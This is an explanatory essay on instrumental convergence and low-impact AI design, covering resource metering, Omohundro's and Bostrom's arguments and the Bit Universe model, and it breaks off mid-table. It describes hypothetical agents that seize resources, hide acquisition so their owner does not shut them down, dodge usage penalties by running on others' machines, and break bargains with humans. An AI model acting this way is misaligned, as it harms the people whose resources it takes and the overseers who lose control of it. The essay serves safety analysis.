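# Instrumental Convergence and the Link Between an AI Agent's Resource Use, Power and Impact

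## Why resource use might stand in for impact

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues to help achieve a final goal. A chess-playing agent and a share-trading agent have different final goals, but both would do better with faster hardware. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the best-known arguments for the claim. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists resource acquisition, self-improvement and self-preservation among the common instrumental goals.

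Researchers in AI safety mostly cite instrumental convergence as a warning about powerful AI systems, but it also serves as an argument for one way to design low-impact agents, which are AI systems that carry out their tasks while changing as little else as possible. Some designs for such agents treat the resources an agent consumes as a convenient stand-in for how much it changes the world. The reasoning is roughly that if almost every goal gives an agent reason to gather resources, an agent that consumes few of them is probably having little effect on anyone. Getting from that premise to that conclusion takes several steps.

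### The low-impact problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to foresee and penalise every disruption. An objective that scores only one aspect of a large environment gives every other aspect zero weight, so a tiny gain on the task can justify a major disturbance elsewhere.

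Greater capability makes this worse. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give the example of an AI told to filter spam from an email account. A weak system would sort the messages, but a very powerful one could shut down the internet. The standard remedy is to add safety clauses to the goal, such as "do not kill anyone" and "do not imprison anyone", but the more the system can affect, the longer the list has to be. The entry *low impact* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, compares such a list to a blacklist, which offers no protection once the system can affect something that nobody thought to include. Compiling the list also requires deciding which features of the world matter, which means writing down a good part of human values.

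Low-impact design tries to do without the list. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, expresses the hope that "big impact" will turn out to be a simpler category than "bad impact". An agent that avoids all big impacts, or checks them with its user first, would then avoid the bad ones along the way. Armstrong and Levinstein write the idea as a formula:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

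Here *u* scores performance on the task, *R* is a penalty that grows with the amount of change the AI causes, and *μ* sets the penalty's weight. *u* has an upper bound, but *R* does not. Suppose *u* runs from 0 for no work to 1 for perfect work, and doing nothing incurs no penalty. Any plan with *μR* greater than 1 then scores below doing nothing, however well it accomplishes the task.

This approach depends on *R*, which is hard to define. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, split the problem into three parts: a baseline world for comparison, a measure of the difference from it, and a model that predicts what an action will do. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started operating, the agent gains by undoing changes that people make. If it is the world in which the agent stops acting from now on, the baseline for a self-driving car halfway round a bend is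 a crash.

The measure is no easier to define, because every action physically alters everything that comes after it, and *R* has to pick out the changes that matter. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would penalize the AI for shifting the probabilities of these quantities' values away from what they would be if nobody had ever switched it on. Naiff and Goel also review a measure called attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could achieve each of a set of different goals after an action with how well it could after inaction. This requires estimating the best achievable score for every goal. They argue that any meaningful definition of impact depends on which changes humans care about, which is the question low-impact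 design set out to avoid. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues still called measuring impact a major open question.

### Metering resources

Resource use is an attractive proxy for impact because it is easier to measure. Companies that rent out computers already bill by the hour, bank statements record spending, and electricity meters record energy use. These measurements require neither a theory of what people value nor a forecast of the agent's effects on, for example, the Shanghai stock exchange. The baseline problem also shrinks, because an agent that is switched off uses almost no resources. An owner can also set a limit on resource use in advance. Amodei and colleagues consider giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, but note that this requires formalising "change to the environment", which a budget in dollars and machine-hours does not.

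Plans for restricted AI systems already include limits on resources. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-based artificial general intelligence as one that follows orders of limited scope, which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Yudkowsky's requirements for such a system include not seeking control of more resources than the task needs and asking the user before taking on new ones. An owner can also enforce such limits. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that these agents need computing power to run, so whoever controls the supply has some control over what they do.

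Measuring an AI's resource use is far from measuring its impact directly. Armstrong and Levinstein's impact penalty uses a long list of quantities about the surrounding world. The list could include the electricity consumption of an entire county, but it has to leave out the AI's own consumption, which depends too directly on whether the AI is on. A resource meter measures only the AI's own consumption, so anyone who relies on it to limit impact needs a reason to think that this consumption is correlated with the AI's effects on the surrounding world.

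### One agent and one report

Suppose the owner of a small consultancy asks an AI agent to compile one report on road accidents in a town. The owner gives the agent 500 dollars, the use of ten rented computers until midnight and a login to the town's accident archive.

A resource is anything that an agent can hold and spend to make more actions available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists computation, information, energy, money, tools and human cooperation. *How to Count AIs* adds permissions, because permission to pass a gate lets an agent reach goals it otherwise could not. Resource acquisition is an increase in the resources the agent controls, for example when a rental company grants it another computer. Resource use is what the agent spends on its actions, such as 40 dollars and six machine-hours.

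Power is the agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether or not it uses that ability. The agent could use its money and machines to send out advertising or flood a website with traffic, and both possibilities count towards its power even if it spends the whole evening tabulating accidents. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from a similar idea of human power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals.

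Impact is the change an agent makes to what other people or agents have or can achieve. The owner's new report is an intended impact, while a crashed archive would be an unintended one. The definition refers to other people because, as Amodei and colleagues argue, avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

Acquisition, use, power and impact often rise together, but any of them can change while the rest stay put:

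- **Acquisition.** The rental company credits the agent with a hundred free hours, valid only on machines that other customers occupy until the credit lapses. The agent holds more than before. It spends no more, can do no more, and has affected nobody.
- **Use.** The agent runs its tabulation on all ten computers when one would do. The owner has prepaid the hours, which lapse at midnight, and the machines would otherwise have stood idle. Use goes up tenfold, and apart from some electricity nothing changes for anyone else. After midnight the agent can do exactly what it could have done anyway.
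- **Power.** A courier firm and an agency for freelance workers start to accept orders from AI agents. The same 500 dollars can now buy deliveries and human labour. The agent's power has grown without any change in its holdings, its spending or its effects so far.
- **Impact.** The login allows the agent to delete records as well as read them. Copying the accident file and deleting it cost the same fraction of a cent, and both actions were open to the agent from the start. If it deletes the only copy, the town loses its records.

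Amodei and colleagues give a starker example of high impact from little resource use. It concerns empowerment, a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent's actions control its future surroundings. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses has at most one bit of empowerment. Conversely, an agent whose every action is written down by a bystander has maximum empowerment, even if it changes little else. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, therefore advises against directly minimising empowerment, because empowerment does not correspond to the agent's impact.

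Much of the literature on resources and power is mathematical and uses a few standard terms. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. It might assign 1 to a complete report and 0 to no report. A reward function scores each state or step of an agent's interaction with its environment. It might give one point for every accident the agent enters in its table. Taylor et al. (2016) distinguish the two by saying that an agent applies a utility function to its own model of the world but receives reward as part of what it perceives.

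A Markov decision process is a model with states, actions and transition rules in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the report agent, a state could record the money left, the machine-hours left and the pages written, and renting an hour would lead to a state with less money and more hours. The discount factor, *γ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight an agent gives to later reward relative to earlier reward. The value of a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by *γ* to the power *t*. A reward ten steps away is therefore worth about 35% of an immediate one if the discount factor is 0.9, and about 90% if it is 0.99. A higher discount factor thus makes more preparation worthwhile for the agent.

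### Three links and two claims

Three links connect an agent's goals to its effects on other people. The first is that goals give agents reasons to gain resources. With more machine-hours, the report agent could check its figures against more archives, and the same hours would help an agent with a quite different assignment. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes an extreme case, an AI that values paperclips and can turn each extra unit of time, energy or material into an extra unit of utility. Such an AI has no reason to stop after a few paperclips, so a simple objective may have an unboundedly large impact. Everitt and colleagues note exceptions, mainly where other agents respond to the agent's goals.

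The next link is that resources give power. The money and computers the agent received for its report would also be useful for many other purposes. This link does not follow from the definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a resource may be irrelevant, expensive or subject to constraints, and that power, as Turner and colleagues formally define it, is not simply the number of resources or actions available.

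Finally, power lets an agent affect others. An agent that can rent every computer in a region can leave other customers without one. It affects them if it does so, or if they change their plans because it might. The agent doesn't need a hostile goal to affect them. *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a capable system that is merely indifferent to what people want can have incentives to exploit them or compete with them.

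A designer who meters resources might rely on either of two claims. The first is that little resource use means little impact, or equivalently, that large impacts always require a lot of resources. The owner of the report agent relies on this claim when she caps spending at 500 dollars and concludes that nothing terrible can happen. The second is that heavy resource use means large impact. She relies on this one when she sees a bill for 50,000 dollars and concludes that the agent must have changed something important.

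Neither claim implies the other. If every large impact takes a lot of resources but much heavy resource use is harmless, a cap on resources protects people, while an alarm triggered by heavy use often goes off for nothing. If heavy use always affects others but sabotage can take few resources, the alarm never goes off for nothing, but the cap doesn't prevent the sabotage. A designer who substitutes resource use for *R* in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula relies on both claims, because the penalty should apply to harmful plans and not to harmless ones. Each claim also has a weaker version, in which the link holds usually but not always.

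Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents have reason to seek, and it does not directly cover how many resources they use or what happens to anyone else. The report agent might have good reason to want a hundred more computers but no way of getting them. It might also get them and leave them idle, in which case it would have acquired more resources without using more.

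## Why more resources help with almost any goal

The argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain resources rests on an old idea, that some means are useful for nearly every end. Thomas Hobbes built his account of power on this idea. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined a person's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", without specifying the good. He classed riches, reputation and friends as instrumental powers, which people use to acquire more power, and he compared power to a heavy body that speeds up the further it travels.

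John Rawls used a similar idea in his theory of fairness. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asked which principles of justice people would agree on if none of them knew their own class, talents or aims in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that these people would want "primary social goods", which include basic rights, opportunities, money and the social conditions that support self-respect. They know they will need an adequate share of these goods to pursue their purposes, whatever those turn out to be.

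Someone assessing an unfamiliar AI system doesn't know its goals, just as the people in Rawls's thought experiment don't know their own. In both cases, useful means are easier to predict than goals. Rawls assumed that people would want more of the primary goods rather than less, whatever their aims, and Omohundro and Bostrom make much the same claim about AI systems and resources.

### Omohundro's chess robot

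Omohundro, a computer scientist, listed resource acquisition among four natural drives of self-improving systems in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). His better-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have such drives. He defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

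The argument begins with a system that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. This system has reason to improve its own software and hardware, because an improvement helps it throughout its future, and to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper, Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. That person would drive in circles, wasting time and energy for no gain by their own standards, and others could exploit the inconsistency. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will come close to maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

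Omohundro argues that goal-seeking AI systems will try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because having more of these helps with almost all goals. He adds that such systems have no built-in concern for anyone they hurt in getting these resources.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that values only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. It therefore has reason to acquire both, including by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also has reason to acquire them early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. If someone else already holds the resources, the robot's options range from trade to theft and murder.

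This example includes two claims, that more money would help the robot win at chess and that the robot would rob a bank. Omohundro's premise that resources are useful supports only the first. The second requires robbery to be the best way to get money after the robot accounts for the chance of getting caught. Omohundro does discuss what might change the robot's calculation, and he proposes giving such systems cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement.

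Omohundro also predicts a drive towards efficiency. A robot that develops a better search algorithm does the work once and benefits for as long as it runs. This makes metered resource use a less reliable guide to what an agent can do, because an agent that keeps improving its efficiency can do more each month with the same amount of electricity.

### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and stated it more carefully. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that several instrumental goals are convergent, and that because they are widely useful, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

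The thesis combines a claim about what is useful with a prediction about behaviour. The prediction applies only to agents intelligent enough to recognise what is useful to them, so Bostrom focuses on agents whose reasoning far exceeds any human's. He also avoids the word "drive", because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

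Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system with no social rivals would still have use for more than a modest amount of resources, such as perhaps the computing power needed to run its mind. People often accumulate wealth for social purposes, such as gaining status, mates and influence, but a system without these motives could have other uses for resources. One reason is that the value of resources depends on what the available technology can do with them. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into faster computation, backup systems or defences, which could easily consume more than one planet's worth of resources.

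Second, acquiring resources would take much less effort. Bostrom imagines self-replicating spacecraft, known as von Neumann probes. Once an agent had launched one successful probe, its descendants could gradually gather resources from much of the observable universe with almost no further effort from the agent. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could then have reason to expand, because it could use distant resources to compute better plans for that planet or to defend it. Each addition might bring much less benefit than the last and still be worth the small effort of acquiring it.

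Bostrom also limits the thesis. Seeking more resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that can't acquire them easily or that lack the technology to turn raw materials into something useful. The same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. For example, rivals might have taken everything within reach before an agent starts. He says that nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations among several powerful agents. His strongest conclusion, that an extremely wide range of goals would lead an agent to seek unlimited resources, applies to an agent with no serious rivals.

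### A larger budget keeps every old option

A short proof captures what these arguments have in common. Let *w* be the amount of resources an agent has, and let *V(w)* be the best utility it can attain with them. If *c(p)* is the amount of resources that a plan *p* requires and *u(p)* is the plan's expected utility, then

$$V(w) = \max_{p\,:\,c(p) \le w} u(p)$$

An agent with ten machine-hours can carry out every plan that needs ten hours or fewer. With one more hour, it can still carry out all of those plans, because it can leave the extra hour unused, and it may be able to carry out others too. The best plan available with eleven hours must therefore be at least as good as the best plan available with ten, so *V* never falls as *w* rises. The proof works for any utility function over plans, whether it concerns chess, road accidents or paperclips.

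The argument shows only that extra resources never make the best attainable result worse, which does not by itself give an agent a reason to seek them. The strength of that reason depends on the slope of *V*, which is the resource's marginal value, or how much better the agent could do with a little more of it. The agent gains from having more when the slope is positive, but has no reason to seek more or turn it down when the slope is zero.

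Extra resources stop helping once a goal is fully satisfied. Suppose the report agent cares only about producing a report that its owner is certain to accept, and needs exactly three machine-hours to do it. *V* rises up to the third hour and is flat after that, so a fourth hour is worth nothing to the agent. The claim that resources help with *almost any* goal therefore requires that *V* still be rising for most goals at the level of resources the agent already has. The proof can't settle whether it is, because that depends on which goals one counts. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine this question.

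Marginal value also determines how an agent should divide its spending. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle," a little more of a resource should add the same expected utility in every part of a system. If another dollar would help the report agent twice as much when spent on archive access as on computers, the agent should move money from computers to archives until an extra dollar helps equally in either. An agent with ample resources overall can therefore still have a strong reason to seek a particular one it lacks.

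*V* also describes the best an agent *could* do. A poor planner might do worse with a larger budget, for example by renting so many machines that it loses track of its results. The proof doesn't cover such an agent, which is one reason Bostrom ties his prediction to intelligence.

### When an agent stops

Most real tasks lie somewhere between a sated goal and an endless one. Suppose the report agent must find one missing accident record, and each machine-hour of searching has an even chance of finding it, independently of the other hours. The report is worth 1 if the agent finds the record and 0 if it doesn't. With *w* hours, the agent's chance of success is

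$$V(w) = 1 - 2^{-w}$$

The first hour takes the chance from 0 to 0.5, the second takes it to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. The gain from hour *n* is the difference between two successive values:

$$V(n) - V(n-1) = 2^{-(n-1)} - 2^{-n} = 2^{-n}$$

Each hour is therefore worth half as much as the one before. The sixth adds about 0.016 and the seventh about 0.008.

Now suppose we deduct 0.01 from the agent's score for each hour it uses, on the same scale as the value of the report. After six hours, its chance of success is about 98.4%, and its net score is about 0.924 after the deduction of 0.06. A seventh hour would lower the net score to about 0.922, so the agent stops at six.

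If using more hours has no downside for the agent, it never has a reason to stop. The hundredth hour improves its chance of success by less than one part in a million million million, but that is still an improvement. This is true even though the goal is bounded, with no result scoring above 1, because the agent's chance of success never quite reaches 1.

Bostrom makes the same point with an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to check, and then recheck, that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for the tests, as long as this has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected utility.

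Suppose a second agent tabulates accidents from an endless supply of records, and every machine-hour's worth of entries adds 0.02 to its score. The score has no upper bound, and the marginal value of an hour never falls. At a cost of 0.01 per hour, the agent gains a net 0.01 from every hour it buys, so it never stops buying. The table shows how many hours each agent would buy at various costs.

| Cost per hour | Agent searching for one record | Agent tabulating without end |
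|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | none |
| 0.01 | 6 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.000001 | 19 | no limit |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

At the highest cost, the agent with the bounded goal buys four hours and the agent with the unbounded goal buys none. The bounded goal gives the stronger reason to acquire each of the first five hours. The first hour, for example, is worth 0.5 to the agent with the bounded goal and 0.02 to the other. A bound on the goal limits how much an agent acquires, but the agent can still have a strong reason to acquire the first few hours.

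Removing the bound on total value doesn't guarantee that an agent will always have reason to use more resources, either. If the *n*th hour were worth 1/*n*, the total value would grow without limit, but if the agent had to give up 0.01 in value for each hour, it would have no reason to go beyond the hundredth. Whether an agent has reason to stop depends on the marginal value of an hour eventually falling below the value given up for it and staying there.

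The table also shows that even a small cost can limit purchases effectively. When the cost falls from one hundredth to one millionth, the searching agent's purchases rise only from six hours to nineteen. This result depends on how quickly marginal value falls, and the cost itself might shrink almost to nothing, as Bostrom's self-replicating probes illustrate. In general, a bounded goal weakens an agent's incentive to acquire resources, but removes it only if the agent is completely sated or if further resources cost something.

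### What the argument assumes

The proof that *V* never falls depends on what economists call free disposal, the ability to leave unwanted resources unused without penalty. Bostrom notes a similar result for information. In formal models its value is never negative, and an agent can always decide as it would have done without it. He adds that these models assume, among other idealisations, that the agent doesn't value or disvalue knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't observe its internal state. The argument about resources has similar weaknesses.

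Upkeep is one of them. Suppose the rental company charges 0.01 for every machine-hour on the agent's account, whether or not the agent uses it. If the company puts ten hours on the account, the searching agent's net score is about 0.899, which is worse than the 0.924 it would get with six. If it can cancel the surplus hours for free, it cancels four and is back at 0.924. Upkeep therefore makes extra resources harmful only when the agent cannot discard them for free, although it also reduces the reason to acquire them. An agent can also have too much intelligence, and Bostrom gives an example from biology. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

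Acquiring resources can also provoke other people. Hobbes wrote that riches combined with generosity are power because they bring friends and servants, but riches without generosity expose their owner to envy "as a Prey". He also warned that anyone who plants, builds or possesses a desirable place can expect others to try to take it. An agent's resources may attract attack, or its efforts to gain more may prompt its owner to switch it off.

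A small risk of this kind can replace a price. Suppose machine-hours are free, but each one the agent takes raises by two percentage points the chance that its owner notices and ends the job with nothing to show for it. The agent's chance of success is then

$$(1 - 2^{-w})(1 - 0.02w)$$

which is highest at five hours, at about 87.2%. A sixth hour would reduce it to about 86.6%. The effect depends on the owner noticing, however, so the same risk gives the agent a reason to acquire resources discreetly. Rivals can also strengthen the pull. If other agents are competing for the same machines, waiting may mean getting none, which is the first-mover advantage that Omohundro describes. An agent under threat may want more resources in order to defend itself. Whether the presence of others restrains acquisition or speeds it up depends on how likely they are to respond and what they can do.

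Finally, an agent may regard resources as bad in themselves. The proof holds for any preference among plans, provided the agent doesn't mind having resources left over. An agent whose final goal was to own as little as possible would be worse off with each resource it gained. Bostrom gives a similar exception for technology, where an agent's final values may forbid it from developing a capability that would be useful.

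Designers can create this exception deliberately. In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, *U = u − μR*, a designer could let *R* be the number of machine-hours the agent uses and set *μ* at 0.01. This has the same effect as the price in the table. The searching agent stops at six hours even if its owner's computers are free, while the tabulating agent carries on without limit. Only a penalty above 0.02 would stop the tabulating agent, and it would then do no work at all. Either agent could still accumulate machine-hours and hold them in reserve, because the penalty applies only to hours it uses.

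An agent might also get around the penalty. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that a system built with an aversion to changing its own code would treat the aversion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to run the modified code. By the same reasoning, an agent penalized for its own machine-hours has reason to use someone else's machines.

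## A model in which agents strip regions they do not care about

An agent usually gains resources by taking them from somewhere, and people may live there or rely on what it takes. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of this situation to study when an agent would leave part of the world alone if it had no preferences about what happened there. They say their theorems are not mathematically difficult, and expect anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious to find them trivial. The model is useful mainly because it makes the argument's assumptions explicit, so one can change them and see what happens.

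### Regions, resources and lunches

The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every time step the agent chooses one action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent also has a set of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones.

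A technology counts as a resource here because it lets the agent convert other resources into something more useful. The prerequisites for space travel also count, because the agent can't affect distant regions until it has them.

After some number of steps the agent halts. Its utility is the sum of its scores for the regions' final states:

$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n)$$

Here *sᵢ* is the final state of region *i*, and *Uᵢ* scores that state. The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest total score, however long it takes.

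An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. The report agent, for example, might give a university's computer room the same score whether the machines in it are running or in pieces. A *null action* produces no new resources, so the agent gets back at most what it put in. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that yields at least one new resource, and in which every action returns all the resources the agent put in. Borrowing a ladder to pick apples is an example. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with, such as picking up fallen apples.

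Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition excludes this example, because it requires each action to return what it uses, and making a panel doesn't. An investment that returned the energy before the agent needed it elsewhere would serve the agent just as well, but the theorems as written don't cover such investments.

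### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that has an optimal plan and is indifferent to region *i*. If region *i* offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the plan leaves spare, then some optimal plan includes a non-null action in region *i*. If the original plan takes only null actions there, the agent can replace them with the lunch. The lunch returns everything it borrows, so the agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere, and the other regions end up in the same states. The agent doesn't care how region *i* ends up, so the new plan is also optimal.

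This shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking the lunch. It might do equally well by leaving the region alone.

Theorem 2 adds a condition that gives the agent a reason to take it. Let *u* be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Let *b* be a plan for those other regions that relies on what the agent gains from a cheap lunch in region *i*, and let *U(b)* be its score there. If the agent is indifferent to region *i* and

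$$U(b) > u$$

then *every* optimal plan includes a non-null action in region *i*. A plan with only null actions there gains no new resources from the region, so it scores at most *u* elsewhere. Taking the lunch and following *b* scores more than *u* elsewhere, and region *i* contributes the same amount either way.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Let *Δᵢ* be the difference between the agent's highest and lowest possible scores for region *i*. Every optimal plan still includes a non-null action there if

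$$U(b) > u + \Delta_i$$

The agent can lose at most *Δᵢ* in region *i*, which happens if the region goes from its best state to its worst. If the region's resources are worth more than *Δᵢ* elsewhere, the agent takes them.

### The Bit Universe in small numbers

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

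Suppose there are two regions. Region A holds four 0s, and each is worth 1 to the agent once it becomes a 1. Region H, where people live, holds four 1s, each worth *w* to the agent (*w* is now a weight, not an amount of resources). The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn two of the 0s in A to flip the other two, and it scores 2 in A and 4*w* in H. If it burns all of H, it can flip every 0 in A and scores 4. If it burns two bits of H, it can flip two 0s in A, then burn one of the remaining 0s to flip the other, for a total of 3 + 2*w*. Burning one or three bits of H is never the best choice, because the extra unit of energy doesn't raise the score in A.

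| Plan | Score | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave H alone | 2 + 4*w* | 2 | 3.6 | **4.4** |
| Burn two bits of H | 3 + 2*w* | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Burn all of H | 4 | **4** | **4** | 4 |

An indifferent agent burns all of H. So does an agent with a weight of 0.4, even though it would prefer H intact, all else being equal. Leaving H alone is optimal only if *w* is at least 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 rather than 1 because the agent can also get energy from A, by burning one 0 there to flip another. Two bits from H therefore raise its score in A by only 1.

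Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. The agent's best score elsewhere is 2 without resources from H and 4 with them, and the most it can lose in H is 4*w*. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent takes something from H if 4 > 2 + 4*w*, or *w* < 0.5. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If H held eight 1s instead of four, the agent could lose up to 8*w* there, and the guarantee would hold only for weights below 0.25. The agent would still burn four of the eight bits at any weight below 0.5.

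The example adds to the argument that a larger budget never hurts by showing that an agent's indifference to people does not protect them, because an indifferent agent has no reason to leave their resources alone. Some concern for them may not be enough either, because the agent weighs it against everything else it could do with those resources.

An agent that cares strongly about H can also harm it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the agent will interfere with H whatever weight H has, because it will burn some bits and set the rest to 1. The small example is an exception only because H already consists entirely of 1s. Suppose instead that H starts as 1, 0, 1, 0, its inhabitants like it that way, and *w* is 2. The agent's best plan is to burn three 0s in A, flip both 0s in H and flip the last 0 in A. This scores 9, compared with 6 for leaving H alone, and it destroys the pattern the inhabitants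 wanted even though the agent takes nothing from H.

### Taking something without stripping it

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that intelligent rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources". Theorems 2 and 3 prove only that the agent takes at least one non-null action in the region, not that it takes everything or does any damage. For example, the report agent could borrow idle university computers overnight without leaving the university worse off.

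In the Bit Universe, every resource gain does damage, because the rules turn a burned bit into X forever. The model therefore assumes a link between taking resources and affecting others, at least in its example, rather than deriving one. The pattern of 1s and 0s shows that an agent can also do damage without taking resources. Flipping a bit uses up energy, so it counts as a null action, yet flipping ruined H, and someone watching only for resources leaving H would have noticed nothing.

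The gap also matters for the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for this claim needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes one that strong.

### Trade as an alternative to seizure

People may be worth more to an agent as trading partners than as raw material. Hall and Waser had earlier argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because they would gain from trade and cooperation. In the region model, trade is one of the actions that yield resources, and the agent chooses it if no other action in that region serves it better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that this favours trade while the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But if no one could stop the agent from rearranging the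 human region, it might gain far more by doing so than by trading.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard bargaining model, in which the terms of a peaceful deal depend heavily on the balance of power. Suppose two sides each have an even chance of winning a war over resources worth 1, and the war would destroy a fifth of them. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4. If an AI instead has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of the resources, it can expect about 0.98 from fighting. A peaceful deal is still better for both sides, but people would keep at most 2% of the resources.

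Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He notes that such models don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. Even between near equals, a deal can fail if one side is getting stronger. The other side knows its rival will be able to demand better terms later, which gives it a reason to attack first.

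Some people appeal instead to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Freedonia, which makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. If each country wants 30 of each, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work on its own and Sylvania needs 50. If they specialise and trade, Freedonia needs 25 and Sylvania 45. This shows that both do better by trading than by not trading, but not whether Freedonia would do better still by taking Sylvania's land.

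The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* draws the same distinction. If people already have guarantees against seizure, comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with them, but it doesn't provide the guarantees. The essay *agi and war* suggests that the powerful often trade with the weak today because most of the value of production goes to people rather than to natural resources or machines, so destroying the people would destroy most of what could be gained. That reason weakens if machines can do the same work.

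The Bit Universe can also show why a bargain might not last. Suppose the people in H give the agent one unit of energy per step for as long as it leaves them alone. After five steps it has more energy than it could have got by burning H. But if it still has 0s to flip elsewhere, an indifferent agent does best to collect the energy and then burn H shortly before it halts. The agent will keep the bargain only if breaking it would leave the agent worse off, or if the agent values keeping it. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might even have reason to change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. The region model can't represent this because it fixes the agent's utility function.

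### Whether agents would simply leave

Another objection is that an advanced AI would not need anything people own. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* that humans are adapted to a thin shell of air around one small planet, while AI systems could expand into the whole universe. He predicts that they will leave Earth and "never look back".

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent may find far more energy in the asteroid belt and still have reason to take what is on Earth as well. To show that it would leave Earth alone, one has to show that the extra resources aren't worth the effort of extracting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt this, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries on average about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter, equivalent to about ten days of sunlight.

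Yudkowsky makes a similar reply in the MIRI essay. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, which he compares to 77 dollars out of a fortune of 170 billion. A billionaire can easily afford to give away 77 dollars, but he won't do it unless he wants to. The same figure also shows how little concern for Earth might be enough to spare it. If an agent's utility rose in proportion to the sunlight it captured, leaving Earth its share would reduce that utility by less than a billionth. An agent that valued a sunlit Earth at more than that would leave the light alone, but the size of the Sun gives it no reason to value Earth in the first place.

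Plentiful resources can protect people if there are enough to satisfy the agent's goal completely. The table shows how this and some other changes affect the two-region example. H starts with four 1s in every case.

| Change to the example | Best score in A without H | Best score in A using H | Weight at which the agent leaves H alone |
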